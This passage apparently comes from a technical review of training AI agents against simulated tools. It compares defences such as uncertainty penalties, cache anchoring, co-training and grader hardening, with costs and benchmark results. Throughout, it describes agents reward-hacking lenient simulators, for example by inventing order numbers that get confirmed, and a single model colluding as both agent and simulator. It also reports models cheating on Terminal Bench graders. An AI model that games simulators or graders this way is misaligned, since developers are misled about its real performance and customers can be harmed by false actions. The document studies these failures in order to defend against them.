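| Raise success | 1 | 1 | 0.60 | 1.00 |

An unconstrained adversary is useful at first. If the simulator wrongly confirms invented order numbers, the policy guesses, and the adversary lowers the policy's reward by refusing those refunds. But once the policy switches to looking up orders, the adversary refuses valid refunds too. Every attempt then fails, so the policy has nothing to learn from. Recorded refunds of real orders prevent this by holding *x* at 1.

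A simulator trained to keep the policy's success rate at 50% refuses one valid refund in six because refusals make the task harder. A simulator trained on the policy's own reward becomes lenient, because confirming numbers the policy made up raises success from 60% to 100%.

### Retraining on the calls the policy now makes

Under the fidelity objective, developers run the current policy, select some of its calls, obtain the real responses, retrain the simulator on them and repeat. This loop resembles DAgger, an older method in which an expert corrects a learner in situations the learner has reached.

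A bound in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL* helps to explain why one round may not be enough. Let δ_i be the simulator's average error at turn *i*, measured on the real histories that the policy reaches. The error is the difference between the real and simulated probabilities of each possible response, summed over all responses. For a dialogue of *H* turns in which no single reward exceeds R_max,

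$$|J_{\mathrm{real}}(\pi) - J_{\mathrm{sim}}(\pi)| \;\le\; R_{\max} \sum_{i=0}^{H-1} (H-i)\,\delta_i$$

Early errors count more because they affect all later turns. With seven turns and an error of 0.05 at each, the bound is 1.4 times the largest reward, or 0.35 times if the only reward comes at the end. Each δ_i depends on the policy, so a simulator that is accurate for the initial policy may be inaccurate for the trained one.

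Choosing which calls to check is difficult while an exploit is still rare. If 1% of attempts use an invented order number, a random sample of 20 attempts has only an 18% chance of including one, and a sample of 100 has a 63% chance. Sampling only successful attempts hardly helps, because about 98% of those don't use an invented number. Checking the kinds of call that have become more common since the last round may work better, because training is reinforcing them.

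Obtaining the real response can be harder still, because it depends on the state of the tool. If the simulator has returned a made-up customer, no real database contains her, and a later refund request on her behalf has no meaningful real answer, so the correction has to start at the first false response. Li and colleagues describe SPA, a method that avoids this problem by running the agent in the real environment and replacing the states the model generated with those the environment returned. They also note that the cheaper sources of training data are less realistic. At the realistic end of the range, WebWorld collected 1.06 million trajectories from the live web. At the other end, a language model generated more than 90,000 transitions without access to a real environment.

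### COMAP

In *COMAP*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a loop that collects fresh transitions as the agent changes. The agent drafts an action, a world model predicts the result, and the agent keeps or revises the draft. The benchmark's environment carries out the chosen action, and its response becomes training data for the world model. The agent and the world model start from the same Qwen3 model and are trained together for three rounds.

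The world model is trained to give the observed next state a high probability and to match the word-by-word probabilities of a teacher. The teacher is a slowly updated copy of the world model that sees the true next state during training. When the world model and its teacher predict different changes, the agent trains on the true next state instead of the prediction, which limits the influence of early mistakes.

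To measure accuracy, Liu and colleagues compared the predicted changes to the state with the real ones, using an F1 score that penalises both missing and invented changes. The averages cover a simulated household, science experiments, online shopping and StableToolBench, a tool-use benchmark:

| World model's training | 4B, average | 4B, StableToolBench | 8B, average | 8B, StableToolBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
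| None | 26.7% | 22.9% | 32.7% | 28.2% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 44.9% | 38.7% | 57.3% | 65.4% |
| Transitions from the current policy | 76.0% | 73.9% | 84.0% | 81.9% |
| COMAP | 85.4% | 79.8% | 90.3% | 88.6% |

Fresh transitions account for about four fifths of the improvement over ordinary fine-tuning, and the teacher accounts for most of the rest. Freezing the world model after its initial training lowered its accuracy on the household tasks by 26.9% for the smaller model and 29.1% for the larger one. This is good evidence that a world model needs new data as its agent changes.

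COMAP is weaker evidence about exploitation because its agent never earns reward inside the world model. The agent uses the world model's predictions only as advice and acts in the benchmark's environment. For the smaller model, average task success rose from 51.5% with the best earlier method to 60.2%. For the larger model, it rose from 69.5% to 72.1%. On StableToolBench, the larger model gained 2.5 points, or about four of the 169 tasks. That benchmark's server is virtual, so the tool results don't include corrections from live services.

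A simulator for reinforcement learning also has to produce many responses in a row. In the science tasks, when the smaller world model predicted from its own earlier predictions, its accuracy fell from 86.1% for one step to 55.4% for five and 32.4% for ten. Retraining improved accuracy at every length (ordinary fine-tuning reached only 7.8% at ten steps), but a ten-call rollout would still contain many errors.

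Initially training the agent to revise its drafts also requires resetting the environment to an earlier state and trying two actions from there. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this suits sandboxes better than live websites or services with irreversible effects.

### A dialogue simulator fitted to a larger model

The paper that gives the bound above also tests a fidelity objective, but it fits the simulator only once. Its method fine-tunes a user simulator on multi-turn dialogues, freezes it and then trains a dialogue agent against it with group-relative advantages. The method aims to stop the simulated user from accepting wrong answers. The simulator has access to the correct answer, so it can detect mistakes.

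The paper presents this as alignment with human behaviour, but in the dialogues its experiments use, a much larger language model, Qwen3-235B, plays the user. The 1,860 dialogues about mathematics and 16,028 about document editing were all held with the untrained agent. The correction signal therefore includes no human responses, and no new data once the agent starts to change.

The table gives averages over three runs, with standard deviations. BLEU measures how closely the wording of the final document matches a reference.

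| Agent's training | Mathematics, accuracy | Editing, BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 ± 0.6 | 32.2 ± 1.5 |
| Fixed recorded dialogues | 85.0 ± 0.0 | 33.8 ± 1.8 |
| Prompted simulator | 89.3 ± 3.4 | 26.1 ± 1.2 |
| Fine-tuned simulator | 91.5 ± 1.3 | 34.6 ± 1.0 |

The editing results are more informative than the mathematics results, where the 2.2-point difference between the two simulators is small compared with the variation between runs. In editing, training with the prompted simulator left the agent worse than it was before training, and its responses grew from about 2,500 to 4,000 tokens. This would fit an agent that had learned to please an undemanding user. Fine-tuning the simulator removed the damage.

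Qwen3-235B also played the user in the final tests and judged the mathematics answers. The fine-tuned simulator had learned to imitate Qwen3-235B, so the agent trained with it had practised on an imitation of the test user. The experiment shows that an agent does better when its training simulator resembles the test user, but it doesn't establish that the simulator resembles people.

### An adversary tied to the recordings

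Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, use the adversarial objective as a defence in offline reinforcement learning. They look for the policy with the best score in the worst simulator that still fits the recordings:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\varphi \in \mathcal{M}_D} J_\varphi(\pi), \qquad \mathcal{M}_D = \Big\{\varphi : \mathbb{E}_D\big[\mathrm{TV}(P_{\mathrm{fit}}, P_\varphi)^2\big] \le \xi\Big\}$$

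P_fit is a simulator fitted to the recordings *D* in the usual way, TV is the total variation distance from MOPO's proof, and ξ limits how far the adversary can depart from P_fit on recorded calls. This adversary can create new errors, whereas worst-case training over a fixed set of simulators can only choose among the errors those simulators already have.

The constraint provides a lower bound on real reward. If the simulator could represent the real environment, the set 𝓜_D contains that environment with high probability, so the policy's lowest score across the set can't exceed its real score. A second guarantee limits how far π̂ falls short of any other policy, and the limit is tighter the better the recordings cover what that other policy does. MOPO offers similar guarantees but, unlike RAMBO, needs an estimate of the simulator's error at every step.

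Nothing restricts the adversary's responses to calls absent from the recordings. In the shop, it would correctly refuse refunds for invented numbers, but it would also refuse honest requests of a kind that nobody had recorded. The policy therefore stays close to the recorded behaviour, as it does under a heavy uncertainty penalty.

The constraint is an average, so it gives rare calls little protection. Suppose ξ is 0.01. If the recordings contain only valid refunds, the adversary can refuse at most 10% of them, since 0.1² = 0.01, and looking up still earns 0.54. If valid refunds make up 1% of the recordings, the adversary can refuse them all. To prevent this, a developer would have to give more weight in the average to the calls that decide the reward.

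Finding the worst simulator exactly is impractical, so Rigter and colleagues alternate between improving the policy and updating the simulator. The simulator's update makes it less likely to produce responses that lead to more reward than average for that call, while keeping it accurate on the recordings. They report better results than earlier methods on D4RL, the collection of robot recordings, and found the adversarial training crucial to those results. The method would need some adaptation for tool agents, because the simulator's update relies on a separate network that estimates future reward, which group-relative training doesn't have.

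### Tasks of medium difficulty

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEnv*, train a simulator for difficulty. It writes tasks, each with a way to check the answer, and does not write the tools' responses. After the agent attempts a batch of *n* task variations and solves *k* of them, the simulator's reward is

$$R_{\mathrm{env}} = \exp\big(-\beta(\hat p - \alpha)^2\big), \qquad \hat p = k/n$$

with a target α of 0.5. The constant β sets how quickly the reward falls as success moves away from the target.

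The choice of a 50% success rate has a mathematical basis. Guo and colleagues show that, under certain assumptions, the strength of the training signal is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the chance of success, and this is largest at one half. A 50% success rate also suits group-relative training, in which a group of attempts at a task provides no training signal if they all have the same result. With eight attempts, this happens less than 1% of the time at 50% success, but 66% of the time at 95% success.

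The agent and simulator both started from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model. The agent's success rate on generated tasks began at 13.8% and then stayed mostly between 40% and 60%, while the answers it had to write grew from an average of 137 to 204 tokens. Its average score on five benchmarks rose from 33.0 to 53.6. It did 12.3% better on function-calling validation tasks than an agent whose simulator also wrote new tasks but was not trained, so adjusting the difficulty added to the benefit of new tasks.

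The reward doesn't measure fidelity, so a simulator can earn it through errors. A simulator that attaches wrong reference answers to half of its easy tasks would hold success at 50% and earn the full reward. So would one that produces a batch of half trivial and half impossible tasks, even though neither half gives a group-relative signal. GenEnv limits how far the simulator can move from its starting point, which makes these outcomes less likely but doesn't rule them out. The household and function-calling tests also score single steps or turns, so they reveal little about errors that build up over a long rollout.

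### One model as agent and simulator

*EnvACE* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model as both agent and tool simulator. The model writes a tool call, then writes the response it expects from the tool, and continues from there. Training rewards all its outputs for the success of the whole attempt, with no term for matching real responses. *EnvACE* aims to avoid building environments, and argues that the agent learns how tools react to its actions.

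The worked example shows how the two roles could collude. Let *p* be the probability that the agent guesses, and suppose the model always confirms valid refunds. Success in the simulated world is then

$$J = 0.6(1-p) + p\,y$$

Training raises *J* by adjusting both *p* and *y*. *J* reaches its maximum of 1 when the model always guesses and always confirms. Guessing scores higher than looking up only when *y* exceeds 0.6. If the model at first refuses to confirm most invented numbers, training makes guessing rarer. This also weakens the pressure to confirm such numbers, which is proportional to *p*. A model that starts out fairly accurate may therefore stay honest, although nothing ensures that it will.

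EnvACE compares each output's reward with the average for its role. This keeps the comparison fair when the roles produce different numbers of outputs, but it doesn't discourage collusion. Suppose two of four attempts succeed through false confirmations, and two fail because the model truthfully reports that the return date has passed. If every attempt has the same number of outputs, the average is 0.5 in both roles, so each false confirmation gets an advantage of +0.5 and each truthful report gets −0.5.

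The reward comes from a program or from a separate judge, Qwen3-30B-A3B, which works through a checklist, so the model can't score itself. A checklist might also require the agent to look up the order, which would catch the guess. It would not expose a false order list, because a judge that reads only the transcript has no real data to compare it with. Training also penalises drift from the original model, but the penalty's weight is only 0.0001.

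Tests with the benchmarks' own tools are the best check on whether the two roles colluded. An 8-billion-parameter model's average score rose from 44.0 to 46.0 on the function-calling benchmark BFCL-v4, from 30.0 to 36.7 on τ²-bench and from 11.4 to 16.0 on VitaBench, a set of service tasks such as food delivery. These scores would probably have fallen if the model had come to rely on false confirmations throughout.

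The telecom score on τ²-bench fell from 20.8 to 17.3, and a 4-billion-parameter model's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks fell from 37.3 to 29.6. Invented responses would do the most harm in long tasks with many responses, but these declines could have other causes. A direct test for collusion would run the same tasks twice, once with the model's own responses and once with real ones, and track the difference during training.

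Xu and colleagues also list results for an 8-billion-parameter agent trained with a separate language model as simulator, which scored 38.5 on τ²-bench, slightly above EnvACE, but only 19.8 on BFCL-v4. The two agents differ in more than their simulators, so these results can't show whether combining the roles is better or worse.

### Searching for exploits and repairing them

The methods so far change the simulator through training, whereas hardening looks for particular weaknesses before the policy finds them. The closest tested design comes from *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026). One language model searches for ways to earn a reward without doing the task, and another repairs the weaknesses it finds, but it repairs graders rather than tool responses.

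The process begins by moving the grader into a separate environment that the agent can't alter. The attacking model then tries to cheat, with the advantage of being able to read the grader's code. If it succeeds, the second model proposes a repair, which has to pass three checks:

- A review confirms that the repair hasn't weakened the grader or changed what the task requires.
- Known honest solutions must still pass.
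- A fresh agent, which sees only the task's instructions, must still be able to solve it.

If the repair fails a check, the second model receives the reason and revises it. If it passes, the attacker starts again on the repaired version. Zeng and colleagues used GPT-5.6 Luna for this work and then tested the graders against three stronger models that had taken no part in the repairs. The table covers 102 tasks from Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, with attackers that could read the grader's code:

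| Test model | Successful attacks, original | After separation only | After repairs | Honest success, original | Honest success, after repairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 82.4% | 89.9% | 49.3% | 90.5% | 92.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% | 93.1% | 91.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.3% | 78.4% | 40.2% | 80.7% | 79.1% |

The loop cut the success rate of attackers who had neither access to the code nor hints about known weaknesses from 43.5% to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, from 69.9% to 12.1% for Opus 5 and from 23.2% to 8.2% for Gemini. A weaker model can therefore remove many of the weaknesses that stronger ones would use. But informed attackers still succeeded in 40 to 63% of attempts. The 102 tasks also all had known honest solutions to replay, which many real tasks lack.

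Repeating the search stopped more attacks than a single repair. In the single-repair comparison, the attacker first collected up to 15 successful attacks on each grader, and the other model then repaired the grader once. With the three checks in place, Opus 5 still succeeded in 83.3% of informed attacks, compared with 63.1% after the full loop. Without the checks, the single repair lowered the attack success rate further, to 72.5%, but Opus 5's honest success rate was 83.0%, compared with 93.8% with the checks, evidently because some of the unchecked repairs blocked legitimate solutions.

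A version for tool simulators would need a different judge, because a language model can often detect that an agent has cheated on a task but can't determine whether order 4417 exists. The attacker would search for favourable simulated responses, and the real tool or an isolated copy would confirm that they are false. The repair could be a rule, an addition to the simulator's prompt or a set of new training examples. The replay check would use recorded calls with their real responses instead of honest solutions.

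Suppose a repair makes the simulator reject any order number that hasn't appeared in an earlier tool response. This blocks invented numbers, but it also blocks a valid number that a customer reads from her receipt. Training would then teach the agent to ignore order numbers that customers provide. Replaying recorded calls would reveal the mistake only if the recordings included such a customer.

### When the policy and the simulator both change

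A falling reward is hard to interpret when the simulator changes during training. *SimWorld Studio* (2026) trained a navigation agent in an environment that became harder in steps, and the agent's success dropped at each new level before recovering. These drops reflected harder tasks rather than a worse agent.

Repairing the simulator causes the same kind of drop in reward. If the support agent guesses half the time and the simulator confirms every guess, its average reward is 0.8. A correct repair lowers this to 0.3. A repair that also makes the simulator refuse one in six valid refunds lowers it to 0.25, and the two drops would look much the same on a training curve. Running each new version of the simulator on a fixed set of recorded calls would distinguish the correct repair from the faulty one. As with varied simulators, all attempts in a group should use the same version.

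The simulator can also forget earlier corrections. Suppose the first round trains it to reject invented order numbers, and the policy stops guessing them. The second round's calls then include no invented numbers. If developers retrain only on those calls, the simulator may start confirming invented numbers again, and the policy can rediscover the exploit.

Keeping all earlier corrections in the training data reduces this risk, but they have to be given a suitable weight. Fifty corrected refunds added to 10,000 older calls make up 0.5% of the data and may have little effect. Repeating them many times could teach the simulator to refuse refunds in general. Limits on each update, like those in GenEnv, slow forgetting and new errors but also slow repairs.

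The available runs were fairly stable. Guo and colleagues saw no collapse over ten passes through their data, and COMAP's world model stopped improving early while its agent kept improving with small fluctuations. But neither run required a policy to unlearn an exploit it had already mastered. If the policy is guessing in nearly every attempt when the simulator is repaired, it has few successes to learn from, just as it does after a late switch to real tools. Developers may then have to go back to a copy of the policy saved before the exploit spread and continue training it with the repaired simulator.

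## Costs, and the case for training on simulation alone

Every defence uses extra computation, real calls or engineering time, and some also discourage honest behaviour. Several research groups have trained agents with simulated tools without any of these defences, and the agents still improved on outside benchmarks. Developers therefore need some reason to expect exploitation before adding a defence.

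### Why simulator errors may not matter

In *Democratizing Tool Learning with Environments Fully Simulated*, Tang, Huang and colleagues (2026) argue that a simulator doesn't have to reproduce the world. If a simulated weather service reports light rain in Seattle on a sunny day, the agent can still learn to choose the right tool, pass the right city and date, and report the result accurately. The wrong forecast doesn't favour one behaviour over another, so it doesn't harm training.

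An exploit also has to occur before training can reinforce it. Tang and colleagues train for 200 steps with 16 tasks per step and eight attempts per task, or 25,600 rollouts. If the untrained agent would try an exploit once in 100,000 rollouts, there is a 77% chance that it never does so during the run. This protects only against rare exploits, since an agent that invents an order number once in 1,000 rollouts would do so about 26 times in the same run.

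### Simulated and real office software

The closest comparison of simulated and real training comes from Simia-RL, the method Li and colleagues published in November 2025 with o4-mini as both simulator and grader. They used OfficeBench, a benchmark of office work in programs such as Word, Excel, a calendar and e-mail. After fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on simulated trajectories, they gave it 64 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks that need one program, either in the benchmark's own environment or in the simulator. The test tasks need two or three programs:

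| Training | Two programs | Three programs |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 57.8% | 27.3% |
| Then reinforcement learning, real environment | 60.8% | 28.6% |
| Then reinforcement learning, simulator | 64.7% | 34.5% |

Li and colleagues explain the simulator's advantage with an example. When the agent makes a mistake, the real environment returns a short, fixed error message. The simulator instead returned a message saying that a proposed meeting overlapped with a lunch break, and the agent corrected the time and earned the reward. An agent trained this way could come to depend on hints that real software never gives, but there is no evidence of this in the test scores.

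The advantage is small. Nearly all the percentages in the paper's results fit sets of 51 two-program tasks and 55 three-program tasks, so the simulator-trained agent solved about two more tasks in the first set and three more in the second. The standard error of each difference is about 9 percentage points if the results are independent. The experiment is good evidence that simulated training can work here, but weak evidence that it works better. Li and colleagues caution that simulation may introduce biases that differ from real deployments.

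They made no such comparison on τ²-bench, because even its real environment needs a simulated user. On that benchmark, reinforcement learning in the simulator raised an 8-billion-parameter model's average over airline and retail tasks from 49.3% to 51.0%.

Tang and colleagues later tested that 8-billion-parameter model on the function-calling benchmark BFCL. It succeeded in 2.0% of multi-turn tasks, compared with 39.9% for the original Qwen3-8B. Exploitation is only one possible cause. Training on a large set of simulated airline and retail conversations before reinforcement learning may have narrowed the model's abilities. Its tool calls may also have been in the wrong format for the test, since several other models scored almost nothing until Tang and colleagues changed how they prompted for calls.

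### One small model in every role

TRUSTEE, Tang and colleagues' method, goes further than Simia-RL by using a single open model, Qwen3-8B, to write the tasks, simulate the user, answer the tool calls and grade the result. The tools exist only as descriptions, taken from ToolBench. The grader receives the user's goal and the tools the agent should call, and gives a score of 1, 0 or −1. Tasks become harder when the average reward exceeds 0.5 and easier when it drops below 0.

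The table gives results for agents built on three models, each before and after training:

| Test | Qwen3-8B-Base | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL, constructed single-turn tasks | 8.4% → 83.9% | 87.8% → 89.0% | 87.8% → 89.7% |
| BFCL, single-turn tasks from users | 4.7% → 72.5% | 82.2% → 81.4% | 80.3% → 82.2% |
| BFCL, multi-turn tasks | 0.0% → 7.9% | 32.1% → 35.6% | 39.9% → 46.4% |
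| τ²-bench, airline | 26.0% → 32.0% | 22.0% → 22.0% | 24.0% → 26.0% |
| τ²-bench, retail | 4.4% → 5.3% | 27.2% → 28.1% | 43.0% → 45.6% |
| τ²-bench, telecom | 1.8% → 6.1% | 9.7% → 16.7% | 15.8% → 17.5% |

The results in the last column are the most striking because the agent improved on every test even though it and the simulator started as the same model. But many of the gains are small. On τ²-bench they amount to one airline task, three retail tasks and two telecom tasks, out of 278 in total. The largest gains are for the base model on single-turn tasks, where the agent mainly has to learn the format of a tool call. It can learn this from a simulator even if every forecast or price the simulator returns is invented.

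A larger simulator didn't reliably help. When Tang and colleagues replaced Qwen3-8B with Qwen3.5-397B, multi-turn success rose from 35.6% to 37.9% for the 4-billion-parameter agent but fell from 46.4% to 41.3% for the 8-billion-parameter agent. They suggest that compressing the large model's weights may have reduced its quality. The result also fits their claim that accuracy is not the main limit at this level of difficulty.

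Their checks of the simulator don't rule out exploitation. DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the tool responses in 100 conversations at 3.77 out of 5, but a judge without the real tools can rate only how plausible a response looks. In a separate test with 410 trajectories, Qwen3-8B's verdicts matched those of a rule-based grader 87% of the time. The rule-based grader rejected 28% of the trajectories that Qwen3-8B accepted, though some of those rejections were mistakes. The test used a fixed set of trajectories, so it doesn't show how often a trained agent could find ones that Qwen3-8B wrongly accepts.

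### A simulator for thousands of web services

In *DeepAgent*, Li, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained a 32-billion-parameter agent that searches a large collection of tools for the ones it needs. They used Qwen2.5-32B to simulate the responses of thousands of outside services. Training lasted 100 steps, each with 64 tasks and eight attempts per task. They rewarded the agent for solving the task and for correct tool calls, and did not divide the advantages by the standard deviation.

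Success rates on four benchmarks suggest that the simulator contributed most of the benefit:

| Agent | ToolBench | ToolHop | WebShop | GAIA | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 60.0% | 38.4% | 32.0% | 46.7% | 44.3% |
| Trained without the tool simulator | 62.0% | 35.2% | 33.6% | 48.5% | 44.8% |
| Full training | 64.0% | 40.6% | 34.4% | 53.3% | 48.1% |

The clearest difference is on ToolHop, which has 995 questions and tools that run as programs. The agent trained without the simulator scored 5.4 points below the fully trained one, about two and a half standard errors. Li and colleagues attribute the difference to unstable real services. They don't say where the tool responses came from when they removed the simulator, so the result doesn't establish that simulated responses are better than real ones.

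The training also wasn't purely simulated, since only 2,000 of about 4,600 examples came from ToolBench, the source of the simulated services. The rest were household tasks in ALFWorld, shopping, web research and mathematics, and this mix may have kept the agent from adapting too closely to one simulator.

GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, is the most realistic test here because the agent used live web search and page reading. After full training, the agent answered 11 more of the 165 questions than it had before. The simulator had imitated different tools, so the gain shows that general skills carried over, but an exploit specific to one simulated tool, such as a booking service, would not appear in this test.

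### Equal numbers of real and simulated trajectories

*From Word to World* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared real and simulated experience without reinforcement learning, by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to imitate 1,000 successful trajectories from one source or the other. The two agents did equally well in SciWorld, a text world of science experiments, and similarly on WebShop. In the Simia-RL experiments, 5,000 simulated trajectories were also at least about as useful for imitation as 5,000 real ones.

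The simulators in *From Word to World* had the advantage of extensive training data, at least 40,000 recorded trajectories for each of these environments. To test whether long rollouts stay accurate, Li and colleagues let seven commercial models act in the simulator and then repeated the same actions in the real environment. The table gives average success rates for a simulator based on Qwen2.5-7B:

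| Environment | Acting in the real environment | Acting in the simulator | Repeating the simulated actions in the real environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 61.5% | 58.2% | 59.2% |
| SciWorld | 45.4% | 42.1% | 41.1% |
| TextWorld | 99.5% | 99.9% | 91.6% |
| WebShop | 30.2% | 21.8% | 20.1% |

On average, then, the simulators did not make these agents look better than they were, but individual agents did have false successes. In TextWorld, a collection of text adventures, GPT-4o-mini succeeded every time in simulation, yet only 69.4% of its action sequences worked in the real game. Li and colleagues found that simulated rollouts by weaker agents transferred less well because their actions differed more from those in the training data. A policy can also move away from that data during reinforcement learning.

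Two of their other results support inexpensive defences. On WebShop, the actions GPT-4o chose in simulation succeeded in the real environment 56% as often as those it chose in the real environment. Starting its rollouts from real search results raised that ratio to almost 100%. In SciWorld, training the simulator on four agents' trajectories instead of one agent's, with the same total amount of data, raised the ratio for GPT-4o-mini from 49% to 81%.

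The tool-use results help explain why simulation can work despite poor accuracy. On StableToolBench, none of seven prompted commercial models reproduced a recorded tool response exactly, and none scored above 14% on word overlap. Fine-tuned models matched 49% of responses exactly. TRUSTEE and Simia-RL relied on prompted simulators, which were probably no better at reproducing exact responses, yet their agents still improved.

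In another experiment, an agent checked with the simulator before making an irreversible purchase on WebShop, and kept shopping if the simulator predicted failure. GPT-4-turbo's success rate rose from 17.7% without checks to 33.3% with at most two, but was only 25.6% with up to 50. GPT-4o kept improving, from 29.4% without checks to 36.7% with up to 50. Li and colleagues suggest that repeated checks change the agent's context and therefore its actions. More checks also give the simulator more chances to approve a bad purchase by mistake.

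### Whether these tests would have revealed exploitation

| Work | Reinforcement learning | Grader during training | Final test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simia-RL | 64 steps | The simulator | OfficeBench's own environment |
| TRUSTEE | 200 steps, 25,600 rollouts | The simulator | BFCL and τ²-bench |
| DeepAgent | 100 steps, 51,200 rollouts | Scores for the answer and the tool calls | Eight benchmarks, with live web search for GAIA |
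| *From Word to World* | None in this comparison | The simulator also predicts success | SciWorld and WebShop |

None of the final tests relied on the training simulator, so an agent that had learned little except exploits would have done badly. An exploit that works on only a few tasks could still go unnoticed. Suppose an agent begins with 50% success on all tasks. Training raises its honest success to 70% on nine tenths of them, and on the rest it learns an exploit that always works in simulation and never in reality. Its real success rate is then 63%, 13 points higher than before training. To detect the exploit, researchers would need to compare that 63% with the agent's success rate in simulation on the same tasks, which is 73%. The main results of the three reinforcement-learning studies don't include this comparison.

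The runs were also short. In the LOGIGEN experiment, the decline in retail tasks began only after about step 600 to 700. The same training would have looked successful at step 200. Steps differ in size between experiments, but none of these three runs is long enough to rule out a similar decline.

In DynaWeb, agents trained only on simulated rollouts tended to do worse than the supervised baseline. These agents had to navigate whole websites, where the content of a page determines the next action, so invented content does more damage than it would in a single weather request.

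### The bill for one training run

Suppose a run has 200 steps, with 64 tasks per step, eight rollouts per task and ten tool calls per rollout. It contains 102,400 rollouts and 1,024,000 calls. Three simulators that each answer every call would produce 3,072,000 responses, and answering 40% of the calls with the real tool would take 409,600 real calls.

Wang, Yin and colleagues estimate that simulating a web trajectory with GPT-4o-mini costs $0.02, or $0.05 with retrieved recordings. At ten calls per rollout, that is $2 or $5 per thousand simulated responses. Prices for real tools vary widely, so the table uses two assumed prices, $1 and $10 per thousand calls. It leaves out the cost of training the policy.

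| Method | Simulated responses | Real calls | Bill with real calls at $1 per thousand | Bill with real calls at $10 per thousand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One simulator, or several taking turns | 1,024,000 | 0 | $2,048 | $2,048 |
| Three simulators, one response each | 3,072,000 | 0 | $6,144 | $6,144 |
| Three simulators, four responses each | 12,288,000 | 0 | $24,576 | $24,576 |
| One simulator with retrieved recordings | 1,024,000 | 0 | $5,120 | $5,120 |
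| 40% real calls | 614,400 | 409,600 | $1,638 | $5,325 |
| Real calls only | 0 | 1,024,000 | $1,024 | $10,240 |

Mixing in real calls makes the run cheaper if they cost less than $2 per thousand. The reasons to simulate an inexpensive search service are therefore speed, reliability and avoiding side effects, rather than price.

Using a stronger simulator changes the cost. Tang and colleagues paid about $30 for each τ²-bench evaluation, in which GPT-4.1 played the user. If each evaluation covered all 278 tasks, a conversation cost about 11 cents, and 102,400 conversations would cost about $11,000. Developers can also run an open model themselves. TRUSTEE's simulator used four GPUs for 30 hours, or 120 GPU-hours. A run with four times as many rollouts would need about 480 GPU-hours, and more if each rollout had more calls.

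An uncertainty penalty can be limited to calls that change data, such as the refund. If these are one call in ten, comparing simulators only on them requires 204,800 extra responses and costs about $410, instead of $4,096 for all calls. This would also avoid penalising order lookups, whose results the simulators can't predict. Using a judge model to compare the responses would add to either cost.

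One-off costs can exceed all of these. Building Firefly's dataset cost about $47,000, or 23 times as much as the simulated run in the table, although that sum includes writing the tasks, and developers can reuse the recordings. Tuning is also expensive, since trying five values of the penalty weight λ with three simulators costs $30,720, and developers must then test each trained policy with real tools.

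### Delay, engineering and lost exploration

At a limit of 60 calls per minute, 409,600 real calls take 4.7 days, while all of TRUSTEE's training on Qwen3-8B took 30 hours. The extra responses for a disagreement penalty cause less delay than real calls because only one response has to enter the rollout immediately. The other simulators can run in the background as long as they finish before the update.

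Writing the tools as working programs avoids many false confirmations, but it can slow training. EnvScaler, a method that has language models write such programs along with databases, took 170 hours to train Qwen3-8B on the same number of processors. Its agent scored 44.5% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, compared with 46.4% for TRUSTEE. With Qwen3-4B, EnvScaler scored 38.8% and TRUSTEE scored 35.6%. The slower environments therefore brought no consistent advantage on these benchmarks, which were not designed to detect exploits.

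Besides costing money, a defence against simulator exploitation can stop an agent from learning useful behaviour. An uncertainty penalty can rule out the best legitimate solution along with the exploit, as in the worked example for MOPO. Cache refusals and adversarial simulators can have the same effect. If the agent would never have found an exploit, the defence causes this loss for no benefit.

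If a defence lowers real success by 2 points and an exploit would lower it by 30, a defence that always works is worthwhile when the chance of learning the exploit exceeds one in 15. If the defence works only half the time, the threshold rises to two in 15. The chance may well be below these thresholds for a weather service, where a false answer rarely brings the agent any reward. It is probably much higher for a refund tool whose simulator has no order database, and a false refund does more harm than a failed benchmark task.

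### The defences compared

| Defence | Error it catches | Error it misses | Main cost | Source of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty penalty | False responses on which simulators disagree | Errors that all the simulators share | Extra responses, tuning, lost exploration | Robots; no published test with tool simulators |
| Varied simulators | Errors specific to one model or prompt | Shared errors, and cheap exploits that work on one simulator | Noisier and slower training | Simulated users and robots |
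| Cache anchoring | Invented responses to recorded calls | Outdated state, and false answers to new calls | Collecting recordings, refusing valid calls | Recorded tool responses, web pages and phone screens |
| Real-call mixing | False successes that the real tool contradicts | Exploits the agent uses only when it recognises the simulator | Delay and side effects | Web pages, text environments and robots |
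| Hardening | Exploits that the search finds | Exploits that the search overlooks | Real responses to confirm each error, and checks on each repair | Graders for command-line tasks, not tool simulators |
| Co-training on real responses | Errors on the calls the policy now makes | Rare calls, and old errors that return | Fresh real responses and repeated retraining | Text environments, a virtual tool server and robots |

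### The missing comparison

No experiment described here trains the same policy with each of these defences on the same budget and then tests it on real tools. Such an experiment could use a shop system with a working database that researchers can copy and reset. It would compare training on simulation alone, training with each defence and training on real tools alone, using the same starting model, tasks and grader. The grader should be a program that inspects the final database, so that the simulator doesn't grade its own responses. In simulated runs, the program would need a record of the simulated state changes, while in the final test it would inspect the real database.

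At an equal number of steps, training with three simulators costs more than training with one. The tool responses for 200 steps with three simulators cost as much as those for 600 steps with one. The policy's own computation also grows with the number of rollouts, so an equal budget would cover somewhere between 200 and 600 steps with one simulator. The policy trained on one simulator would then get more practice, but also more time to find an exploit.

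Researchers would test every saved version of the policy on the same tasks with simulated and real tools, and track the transfer gap past the point where LOGIGEN's agent began to decline. With success rates around 60%, each training method needs about 1,500 independent test attempts for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference. Repeating the training several times would separate the effect of the defence from luck in a single run.

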